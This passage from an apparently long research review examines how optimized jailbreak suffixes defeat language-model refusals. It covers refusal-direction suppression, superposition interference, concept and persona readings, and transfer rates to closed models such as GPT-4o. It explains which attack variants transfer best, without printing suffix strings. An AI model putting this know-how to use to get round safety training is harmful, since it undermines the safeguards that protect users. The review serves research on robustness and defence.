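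The difference probably comes from how the answers begin. A list starts with "1." and a first item, which leaves no natural place for "I cannot". Qi and colleagues showed that safety training in Llama-2-7B-Chat depends heavily on the first few tokens of the answer, so a list may get past the point where a refusal would normally come. A poem can begin in many ways, including with a refusal. Zhao and colleagues compared the model's final activation before the answer with and without each suffix. On harmful requests, the poem suffix barely changed it (a correlation of 0.95), while the correlation for the numbered-points suffix was only 0.47.

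If this is right, a suffix could act as a request for a format, unrelated to agreeing or to a character, and compliance would be a side effect. That fits the competing-objectives account fairly well, because in prefix injection, too, the model follows a harmless-looking instruction about the form of its answer and reaches a point where refusing is unnatural. Replacing the suffix with a plain request for numbered points would test the comparison. If the plain request weakened refusals much less, the format could not be the whole explanation.

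In a version of the experiment with no unreadable string, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 harmless examples at a time and then gave it the harmful requests. It answered 0.5% of them after training on ordinary examples, 4.9% after poems and 72.7% after numbered points. Training changes a model much more thoroughly than a prompt does, but the contrast between poems and lists appeared again, which makes it less likely that the difference between the two suffixes was a fluke of the search.

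The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, searching for suffixes using harmful requests and answers, then adding those suffixes to harmless prompts and looking for changes in style. One suffix made of real tokens, which succeeded on 77.8% of harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, turned 78.6% of harmless answers into bullet points. So searching for compliance and searching for a list format produced similar results. Two suffixes made of numbers each succeeded on about 90% of harmful requests. One made many harmless answers look like programs in BASIC, an old programming language, and the other made them repetitive.

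This second set of results is weaker evidence about ordinary jailbreak suffixes. Zhao and colleagues picked these examples by eye and report recognizing no style in other suffixes. They also used whole answers as optimization targets, so the suffixes could carry the style of those answers, whereas GCG usually targets only the opening words. The BASIC suffix elicited compliance with harmful requests more often than it imposed its style on harmless ones, which leaves open whether the style causes the compliance or only accompanies it.

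### What the concept directions measure

Scherbakov and colleagues measured suffixes against their 1,036 concept directions rather than one feature chosen in advance. They found movements towards unsafe concepts, but how much this shows about a suffix's meaning depends on the details of the method.

The researchers wrote only a one-sentence description of each pair of opposite concepts, and language models used it to write 1,000 stories for each side, in five languages and ten genres. The resulting directions also picked out relevant passages in real conversations and web pages, so they capture more than the habits of the models that wrote the stories.

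For a suffix, the researchers averaged the activations over all requests and calculated how much closer the average moved to the unsafe side of each pair v:

change = cos(average without suffix, v) − cos(average with suffix, v),

where v points towards the safe side. The largest change on Qwen3-8B was 0.20. These are the pairs that moved most on the three models, leaving out near-duplicates.

| Model | Some of the largest movements |
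|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | From resisting hypothetical framings to complying with them; from rejecting ciphered harmful requests to fulfilling them |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | From pursuing the true objective to pursuing a proxy; from inclusive to exclusive design |
| Gemma-2-9B | From refusing to disclose secrets in role-play to disclosing them; from treating some rules as non-negotiable to treating all as flexible |

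The ciphered-request direction is the difference between two stories with the same setup, one in which a character rejects a ciphered request and one in which the character fulfils it. The cipher appears in both stories and mostly cancels out, leaving the difference between rejecting and fulfilling. Movement along this direction is therefore weak evidence that Qwen3-8B reads the suffix as coded text. The ten directions with the largest movements on Qwen3-8B all contrast declining something unsafe with going along with it, so a single general shift towards compliance could produce the whole list.

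A related pair is harder to dismiss. It contrasts applying a policy to plain text with complying with encoded requests, and it appears in the top ten for each of the three models on at least one set of requests. Its two sides may differ in encoding as well as compliance. Researchers could remove what the pair's direction shares with directions for other kinds of refusal, then measure whether the suffix still moves activations along the remainder.

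Many directions in the collection overlap. In Qwen3-8B, the direction from coldness to warmth has a cosine similarity of 0.943 with the direction from indifference to empathy. If a prompt moved the activation only along the second direction, the measured movement along the first would be 94% as large. Six underlying directions account for 64% of the variation among all 1,036, so the ten largest movements can represent far fewer than ten separate findings. Llama's movement towards "exclusive design" is probably a result of this overlap, since it is hard to see why a suffix would convey anything about accessibility.

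The comparison also lacks control strings. Scherbakov and colleagues compared each request alone with the same request plus an optimized suffix, so part of the movement could come from adding any odd string. Their random controls were directions for pushing activations, not strings. Arditi and colleagues did test random strings, on a much smaller Qwen model, and found that the refusal signal stayed high. Adding an odd string is therefore unlikely to explain all of the movement, but it could still explain some.

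Another worry is that the readings might only reflect whether the model complies. On the larger set of requests, the attack succeeded 38.1% of the time on Llama and 9.8% on Gemma, yet the largest movements were about equal, 0.152 on Llama and 0.153 on Gemma. Since about nine in ten attacks on Gemma failed, most of its movement cannot be a by-product of successful compliance. Either the suffixes pushed Gemma towards complying but not far enough, or the measure responds to odd strings in general. Comparing successful and failed suffixes on the same model would help to distinguish these explanations, and would avoid comparing cosines across different networks.

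Pushing activations back towards the safe side is a stronger test because it changes the model's answers. On Qwen3-8B, even pushes in random directions stopped many attacks, but pushes along the concept directions worked much better.

On Llama, how much the concept directions outperform random ones depends on whether the random ones are added or subtracted. The concept directions lowered the harm score from 0.340 to 0.201. Adding random directions barely changed the score, but subtracting them lowered it to 0.263. Either is a fair control because the sign of a random direction is arbitrary, and such differences are unsurprising with only three random directions. The advantage was clearer on a second set of 100 requests, where the concept directions lowered the score from 0.371 to 0.192 and random directions at the same strength never lowered it below 0.318.

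Pushing activations further towards the unsafe side hardly helped the attacks, at best raising the score from 0.527 to 0.586 on Qwen3-8B and from 0.340 to 0.363 on Llama. If the suffixes had worked by moving activations part of the way along these directions, one might expect a further push to turn many failures into successes. Perhaps the suffixes had already moved the activations as far as was useful, or the remaining failures had other causes.

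These experiments show that at least some suffix attacks work partly through directions the model also uses for ordinary stories about compliance and refusal. This is evidence against explaining those attacks by a flaw unrelated to learned concepts. It does not show that the suffix expresses those concepts, because a flaw could also activate them.

### How unrelated concepts can add up to agreement

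A network can activate a concept by accident because of the way it stores concepts. If each concept had its own direction at right angles to all the others, a layer with 4,096 numbers could represent only 4,096 concepts. Networks seem to represent many more by using directions that overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. This overlap causes interference, in which activating one concept also slightly activates others. Interference normally does little harm because only a few concepts are active at a time.

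Let v_j be the direction for concept j, with length 1, and let a_j be how active the concept is. If the activation h is the sum of all active concepts, reading off concept j gives

v_j · h = a_j + Σ a_i (v_j · v_i), summed over all other concepts i.

The first term is the concept itself, and the rest is interference.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers but stores three concepts:

- agreement: (1, 0)
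- computer code: (0.6, 0.8)
- German: (0.6, −0.8)

Suppose also that readings below 0.8 have no effect on later layers. A prompt containing code gives the activation (0.6, 0.8). The reading for code is 1, and the reading for agreement is 0.6, which is below the threshold. A German prompt also gives a reading of 0.6 for agreement. But a string that contains both code and German gives (0.6, 0.8) + (0.6, −0.8) = (1.2, 0). The reading for agreement is then 1.2, which is above the threshold, although nothing in the string expresses agreement. The readings for code and German are both 0.72, so they have no effect. A strong expression of agreement would produce exactly the same activation, so later layers process the two identically.

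If code and German rarely occurred together in training, this arrangement would have caused few errors, so training would have done little to change it. A gradient search would find the combination quickly, since both kinds of token raise the reading. In a real network, the overlaps are smaller but there are more concepts to combine. Twenty unrelated concepts, each with an overlap of 0.05 with agreement, would together contribute 1.0.

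The resulting string would look like many real suffixes, with scraps of code and foreign words that have no obvious connection. Geiping and colleagues interpreted such scraps as strategies, such as switching languages to escape the model's usual answers. If interference were the cause instead, a German fragment would matter only because the direction for German happens to overlap with another direction.

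The idea goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which found that small artificial networks become easier to attack as they pack in more concepts per dimension. It made only tentative claims about how far this explains attacks on real models. Conversely, Gorton and Lewis (2025) showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that similar small networks packed in fewer concepts when trained to resist attacks. In an ordinary image classifier, they estimated that a strong attack increased the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. Attacks should have this effect if they work by combining many small overlaps.

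Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted the attacks themselves. They trained small networks to decide which of several classes had the most evidence in the input, while forcing all the information through a narrow layer. If E is the matrix that maps the input into that layer, and w_s and w_t are the directions for the true class and the false one, the most effective small change to the input is proportional to

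Eᵀ(w_t − w_s).

Attacks found by gradient search closely matched this formula, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. When the layer was wide enough to give each class its own direction, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

Image classifiers followed the same pattern less exactly. Altering a picture of a truck so that a classifier labeled it a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps between the class directions. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the classifier represented ten classes in a layer of two numbers, and 0.16 when the layer had ten numbers. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that there are other weaknesses too.

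Neither study examines jailbreak suffixes, and an attacker can change text only in whole tokens, unlike an image. But language models do have to let directions overlap. Stevinson and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B computes probabilities for more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096 numbers, so most of the directions that make particular tokens likely cannot be at right angles to all the others.

Superposition makes the two sides of the image dispute compatible. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a classifier can learn from apparently mislabelled pictures because the alterations contain combinations of useful circuits that interfere. On this account, an attack activates a real concept that is connected to the input only by accident. Similarly, Marks and colleagues could be right that a suffix exploits a bug, even if the bug works by activating a learned concept of agreement or of an Assistant who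 complies.

Interference also limits what the experiments with concept directions can show. A reading along a direction is the sum of both terms in the formula, so it is equally high whether the model has recognized agreement in the suffix or unrelated concepts have added up to it. Pushing the activation back also works in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to identify which concepts the suffix's tokens activate in earlier layers. A few concepts related to agreement would suggest that the suffix carries a hidden message, while many weak and unrelated ones would suggest interference. Because any odd string may weakly activate many concepts, researchers would also need to compare the suffix with strings from failed searches.

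### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

A similar measurement could test whether suffixes make the model adopt a different character. Researchers find a persona vector, a direction in activation space for a character trait, by comparing the model's activations when prompts elicit the trait with those when prompts elicit its opposite. The Assistant Axis runs from the usual Assistant towards other characters. If a suffix changes the character, it should move activations along several persona vectors at once, and perhaps away from the Assistant's end of the axis. A suffix that only disables refusal should move them little along the vectors for traits unrelated to compliance.

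Scherbakov and colleagues mention persona vectors as a related method but did not measure their suffixes along them or along the Assistant Axis. Some of their own pairs are close substitutes, including compassion and cruelty and the Big Five personality traits, such as agreeableness. None of these is among the ten largest movements on any of the three models. This is only weak evidence against the suffixes bringing out a generally malicious character. Such a character should have caused a movement from compassion towards cruelty, but the movement could have been too small to rank in the top ten.

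The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct provide some support for a milder change of character. On both sets of requests, the model's ten largest movements include one from disagreeing truthfully under pressure from the user to agreeing sycophantically. This would be expected if the suffix selected an Assistant with the usual manners but too much eagerness to please, or if it made the model more compliant in general, since sycophancy is a form of compliance. Measuring movement in the same direction on harmless questions would help distinguish between these explanations.

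## How well do suffixes transfer to other models, and why?

A suffix transfers when it works on a model it was not optimized against. Transfer is another way to tell a learned concept from a flaw. A suffix that exploits an accident in one network's weights should fail on other networks, as Nakkiran's network-specific images did on newly trained classifiers, while one that conveys something models learn from similar text should often work on them too.

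A suffix without a real meaning can transfer because two models share a flaw, especially if their developers started from the same pretrained weights. A suffix with a real meaning can also fail on a second model that is harder to jailbreak. To use a transfer rate as evidence about meaning, we therefore need to consider how the two models are related and how easily the second can be jailbroken.

### The 2023 results on closed models

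Zou and colleagues optimized two suffixes on Vicuna models and a third on both Vicuna and Guanaco models. Guanaco, like Vicuna, is a family of open chatbots built on Meta's LLaMA. These were the attack success rates in 2023 on the 388 harmful requests mentioned earlier, against five closed models, whose weights the researchers could not see.

| Model | Request alone | Better Vicuna suffix | Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | Any of several suffixes |
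|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column counts a request as answered if any of the three suffixes, or a longer one made by joining them, worked, so it measures the model's vulnerability better than it measures how well a typical suffix transfers. The rates for Google's PaLM-2 are also inflated, because the researchers checked eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any of them was harmful. The rates for Claude may understate the model's own vulnerability, since Anthropic's chat interface seemed to filter some requests before they reached the model.

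The last column also shows that different suffixes tended to succeed on the same requests. On GPT-4, the joined suffix worked 24.2% of the time. If it and the two suffixes in the table had succeeded independently, at least one of them would have worked on 1 − 0.655 × 0.709 × 0.758, or about 65% of requests. The actual figure was 46.9%, even with a fourth string included. Part of a suffix's apparent power therefore comes from the model's weak refusal of particular requests.

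### Imitation and overfitting

Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. In image recognition, attacks transfer much better between a model and an imitation of it than between independent models. Zou and colleagues point out that this may explain the high rate on GPT-3.5, and that the lower rates on GPT-4 and Claude 2 may therefore make those models look more robust than they are. They suggest building similar imitations of the other models and measuring whether transfer to them improves.

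They took a step in this direction by optimizing suffixes on LLaMA models trained on Claude's answers. On average, these suffixes transferred better to a set of closed models than suffixes from the other sources they tried. But an average over several targets cannot show whether the gain came from Claude. The imitation explanation predicts an improvement mainly on Claude, and a general improvement would need another cause.

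The same study found that a longer search can make a suffix transfer less well. In a 500-step search on four Vicuna and Guanaco models, the loss fell steeply and success on closed models rose during the first half, but in the second half the loss levelled off and success declined. The researchers describe this as a sign of overfitting, in which a search fits peculiarities of the models it uses.

A simple account of the decline divides the benefit of each swap into two parts:

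improvement on the source model = shared part + part specific to that model.

The search selects token swaps by the sum of their shared and specific parts. Early on, many swaps with a large shared part are available, and these also help on other models. As they run out, the search increasingly selects swaps for their specific part, and some of these replace tokens that had been helping on other models. If this is right, both sides of the features-or-flaws dispute can be partly correct about a single suffix, which contains more of the flaw the longer the search runs. However, the experiment did not measure the two parts separately, so this account remains a conjecture.

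### Failures to replicate

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested transfer on 13 open models. They repeated the 2023 searches on the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models, with three suffixes for each combination. They subtracted each model's success rate without a suffix from its rate with one, to avoid crediting the suffix when a model already answered harmful requests. They also used a more varied set of requests and judged responses with a trained classifier, whereas the 2023 study had looked for refusal phrases.

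Some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B, the average increase was zero. Developers had trained these three with preference optimization, which adjusts a model according to which of its answers people or a reward model prefer. Suffixes optimized on such models did no better on other models. Those found on Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on Llama-2-13B-Chat, and those found on the 13B model failed on the 7B model.

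The failure of suffixes to transfer between related models is weak evidence that they exploit accidents of individual networks, because many of these suffixes barely worked on the model they were optimized on. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, suffixes optimized directly on the model raised the success rate by only 4 percentage points on average, and two of the three obtained no harmful answer after a 24-hour search.

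Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They claim that GCG does not reliably find suffixes that transfer to preference-trained models, but say their results neither prove such suffixes impossible nor contradict the 2023 measurements. The 2023 rates describe only a few suffixes, which may have been unusually good.

They also found that a suffix can be universal without being transferable. On models trained only to imitate example answers, suffixes fitted to 25 requests also worked on requests from different areas, including hate speech, but such suffixes often failed on other models. One would expect this pattern if the suffixes act on the model's refusal and not on the topic of the request.

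### Newer closed models

Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) report much higher rates on closed models in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*. One optimized prompt obtained harmful answers to 76% of 50 new requests on GPT-4o and 66% on o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. The rate was 90% on DeepSeek's reasoning model.

These headline figures come from a variant that, like AutoDAN, starts from a human-written jailbreak, so they do not describe unreadable suffixes. The rates below compare the variants, all of which the researchers optimized on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.

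| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GCG suffix | 20% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| GCG with the new objective | 86% | 30% | 22% | 22% |
| Standard AutoDAN | 72% | 14% | 56% | 60% |
| AutoDAN with the new objective | 90% | 52% | 76% | 86% |

Standard GCG and standard AutoDAN both aim for an affirmative opening, but on GPT-4o the AutoDAN prompt, which began as human-written text, worked 28 times as often as the GCG prompt. This is what we would expect if meaning transfers between models and accidental features do not. But on Llama-3, the prompts that standard AutoDAN tailored to individual requests succeeded only 2% of the time, so its success on GPT-4o probably owes more to the human-written starting text than to optimization on Llama-3. Standard GCG also succeeded only 2% of the time on Llama-3, so it had little to transfer.

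The second row is the most informative about suffixes. The search for these strings started without a human-written jailbreak, yet they worked on about a fifth of requests to GPT-4o, another company's model that was not used in the search. A quirk found only in Llama-3's weights would not produce that result. However, the figures are for the best of 50 suffixes, and Huang and colleagues found that fewer than a tenth of suffixes fitted to one request on one model were broadly effective. Most of the others may depend on quirks of a single model.

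### What predicts success

Suffixes vary so much that a study needs many of them to find out what the successful ones have in common. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four small open models by running GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests. They then tried each suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for, giving 990,000 combinations per model. Most of their analysis therefore concerns transfer between requests (universality), but they also tested transfer between two of the models.

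Their three main predictors use the refusal direction r̂. Let a be the activation at the end of a request, and a′ the activation at the end after the suffix is added.

- Refusal connectivity is r̂ · a, which measures how strongly the request alone activates refusal.
- Suffix push is r̂ · a − r̂ · a′, the amount by which the suffix lowers that signal.
- Orthogonal shift is the length of whatever remains of the change a′ − a after removing its part along r̂.

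Suppose, as in the earlier two-number example, that r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and a harmful request produces the activation (5, 3). Its refusal connectivity is 5.4. If a suffix changes the activation to (2, 1), the component along r̂ drops to 2, so the push is 3.4. The rest of the change is (−0.96, 0.72), and its length, 1.2, is the orthogonal shift.

The researchers fitted a logistic regression, in which

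log odds of success = β₀ + β₁ · connectivity + β₂ · push + β₃ · shift + further terms.

The other terms account for interactions between the predictors and for requests and suffixes that are unusually weak or strong. Each predictor is measured in standard deviations, so the coefficients are comparable. The revised study appeared in a journal in June 2026 with these coefficients.

| Predictor | Qwen-2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
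|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

On Qwen, a push one standard deviation stronger multiplies the odds of success by e^3.05, or about 21, which would raise a 1% chance to about 18%. On Llama-3.2, the factor is only 2.9. Push has the largest coefficient on every model except Vicuna, where the request matters more than the suffix. Orthogonal shift has a positive coefficient on all four models when it is the only predictor, but the coefficient becomes negative on two of them when push is included. Suffixes that push hard also tend to change the activation in other ways, so when shift is the only predictor, its coefficient partly reflects the effect of push.

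Arditi and colleagues saw this mechanism with one suffix, and the importance of the push confirms it on a far larger sample. This doesn't explain why a given string lowers the refusal signal, or why it would also do so in a second model.

An experiment gives some support for the effect of connectivity. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues reworded the requests and found that wordings that activated refusal more strongly were harder to jailbreak, but the correlations were tiny (−0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama-3.2).

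The study also found that a suffix made for one request works slightly better on similar requests. The coefficients for similarity ranged from 0.04 to 0.23 when the researchers measured it with an independent language model, and from 0.06 to 0.65 when they used the attacked model's own activations. Similarity explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success. The researchers conclude that the geometry of suffixes is "only loosely tied to linguistic form".

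That conclusion goes further than the test, which compared requests but not the wording of suffixes. "Please agree to this" means the same thing whether it is attached to a question about stop signs or one about tax fraud. A suffix that carried a general instruction to agree should therefore work about equally well on similar and dissimilar requests, and so should one that exploited a general fault in refusal. The weak effect is evidence only against the idea that suffixes work by changing the topic or sense of a particular request. Testing whether a suffix's content matters would require comparing suffixes with each other, for example by checking whether those with related words succeed on the same requests and models.

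### Four explanations of transfer

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a suffix might work on a second model, and each implies a different pattern.

| Explanation | Where suffixes should transfer best |
|---|---|
| Shared learned concepts | Between models that learned from similar text, with harmless strings as well as jailbreaks |
| Imitation | Between a model and others trained on its answers |
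| Similar refusal training | Between models whose developers taught refusal in the same way |
| Similar geometry | Between models that arrange their activations alike |

Imitation is consistent with the high 2023 rate on GPT-3.5, but it cannot fully explain transfer, because the suffixes also worked on PaLM-2 and Claude 1, which Vicuna's developers had not imitated. Imitation can also copy a model's refusals without copying whatever makes them robust. Meade and colleagues trained a base model on the answers of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The resulting model gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of plain requests across five sets, compared with 0% for the original. GCG nevertheless broke it quickly, while the original was slow and hard to attack.

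Similar refusal training poorly explains which suffixes transfer. It predicts easy transfer between Llama-2-7B-Chat and its larger version, but tests didn't show this, though the suffixes used were weak. Refusal training better explains how much a target model resists. In the 2024 tests, suffixes from many sources worked on models trained only to imitate example answers, while hardly any worked on preference-trained models.

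A compliance threshold can explain this pattern, even if the same fraction of a suffix's push carries over between models in both directions. Suppose that fraction is half, and that a weakly trained model complies once the push exceeds 2, while a strongly trained one complies only above 5. A suffix optimized on the strong model must push by more than 5, so more than 2.5 carries over to the weak model, which complies. A suffix optimized on the weak model may push by only 3, so 1.5 carries over to the strong model, which refuses.

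Ball, Hasrati and colleagues observed this kind of asymmetry. Suffixes from Llama-3.2, the more strongly safety-trained of their two models, worked on Qwen far more often than Qwen's worked on Llama-3.2. The push again predicted success when suffixes were transferred from Llama-3.2 to Qwen, with a coefficient of 1.34, but transfers from Qwen to Llama-3.2 succeeded too rarely to analyse. There can therefore be a substantial shared effect even when the success rate is near zero, and studies of transfer would be more informative if they also reported how far each suffix lowered the refusal signal in the second model.

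### Two kinds of similar geometry

The geometric explanation comes in a strict version and a looser one. On the strict version, two models must use the same directions for the same things, so that a change that suppresses refusal in one has the same effect in the other. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, show that attacks through text do not need this. They consider a network that converts an input x into a representation φ(x) and computes its output as

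f(x) = w · φ(x),

where w is a list of weights. A second network uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix, such as a rotation. The matrices cancel, so the two networks give the same output for every input. Any text that fools one must fool the other.

An attacker who instead adds δ directly to the representation changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. If w = (1, 0), δ = (1, 0) and Q is a quarter turn, the first change is 1 and the second is 0. For a random rotation of a representation with H numbers, the effect on the second network averages zero, and its typical size is 1/√H of the original effect. With 4,096 numbers, that is about 1.6%.

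The group's experiments followed this pattern. Attacks made of vectors that correspond to no real tokens jailbroke the language model they were optimized on, but mostly failed on other models of the same width. GCG suffixes did transfer among 16 models that process both images and text. Gupta and colleagues optimized each suffix on two of these models and tested it on the other 14 without images. A single suffix's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% across the new models, and tended to be higher on those built on the same language model as the two sources. Sharing the image-processing component made little difference.

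The proof assumes that the two networks respond identically to every input. Real models respond alike to ordinary text because they learned from similar collections of it, but almost nothing in those collections constrains their responses to a string of fragments. Those responses can differ greatly, as the range from 0% to 100% shows. So the theorem explains how a suffix can transfer between networks with different internal coordinates, but not why two separately trained networks would respond alike to an unreadable string. Models built on the same language model may do so simply because they inherited the same weights, and with them the same flaws.

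The looser version of the explanation requires only that two models treat the same texts as alike. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measured this in 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they listed the 100 others whose activations in a given model were closest to it. They then scored each pair of models by dividing the number of neighbour pairs found in both models' lists by the number found in at least one. If two models agreed on 50 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, the score would be 50/150, or one third. Rotating or rescaling a model's activations does not affect the score.

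They then ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model, ten times each, and tested how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another. They measured the probability that a prompt that worked on the second model had been stronger on the first than one that failed. The prediction was never poor between very similar models, but it ranged from good to bad between dissimilar ones. The relationship was tighter when both models had at least 14 billion parameters.

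This correlation could arise because similar models also tend to have similar safety training. To test this, Angell and colleagues deliberately made models more similar by training one to imitate another's answers to harmless instructions only. They mixed in some of the imitator's own refusals to preserve its ability to refuse. The two models' representations became more alike, and jailbreaks that worked on the imitator then worked better on the model it imitated.

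This experiment is the most useful one for comparing the explanations. The imitator was never trained on the other model's refusals, so shared refusal training cannot account for the improvement. Imitation is also one way of producing similar geometry, so the two are not really competing explanations. Because the measure records which harmless texts a model groups together, it comes close to measuring shared concepts.

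This result applies less directly to unreadable suffixes. The 10,329 prompts came from 33 jailbreak strategies, many of them readable, and a role-play prompt would be expected to work on two models that understand stories similarly. The imitator may also have learned the other model's usual openings from its harmless answers, and openings matter a great deal for jailbreaks. Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, beyond any gap in safety training. But models that organize concepts similarly could also share accidental overlaps between those concepts, so the correlation is compatible with both shared meaning and a shared flaw.

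### Evidence for shared concepts

If suffixes transfer because models have learned the same concepts, optimized strings should also transfer when no refusal is involved, and to some extent they do. The garbled harmless prompts that Melamed and colleagues found on Vicuna often worked on closed models from three companies. Zou and colleagues also cite a 2023 result by Jones and colleagues, who optimized three-token prompts to make GPT-2 produce toxic text. About half of them had the same effect on OpenAI's later model davinci-002. GPT-2 had no refusal training for the prompts to defeat, although prompts this short may work through a single suggestive word.

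Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023), in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, looked for such concepts inside GPT-2. They compared the model's internal representations of an optimized string and of ordinary sentences. The string was closest to the racist text it had been optimized to elicit and to other racist sentences not used in the search. They suggest that the model in effect receives a meaningful input and continues from it. If other models group the same sentences together, they might also represent the string close to those sentences, which would explain transfer.

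The researchers offer this as a hypothesis and call transfer an open problem. As with Scherbakov and colleagues' concept readings, the resemblance may only reflect what the model is about to write. The researchers also worked with only one old model, so they could not check whether the string had the same neighbours in another model.

That check would be worth making on suffixes that transfer between two separately pretrained models. If a suffix's tokens activated the same few concepts in both models, and suffixes that work on only one model did not, shared meaning would best explain the transfer. If the refusal signal fell in both models but the suffix activated unrelated concepts in each, the models would share a weakness in refusal but would not represent the suffix as meaning the same thing.
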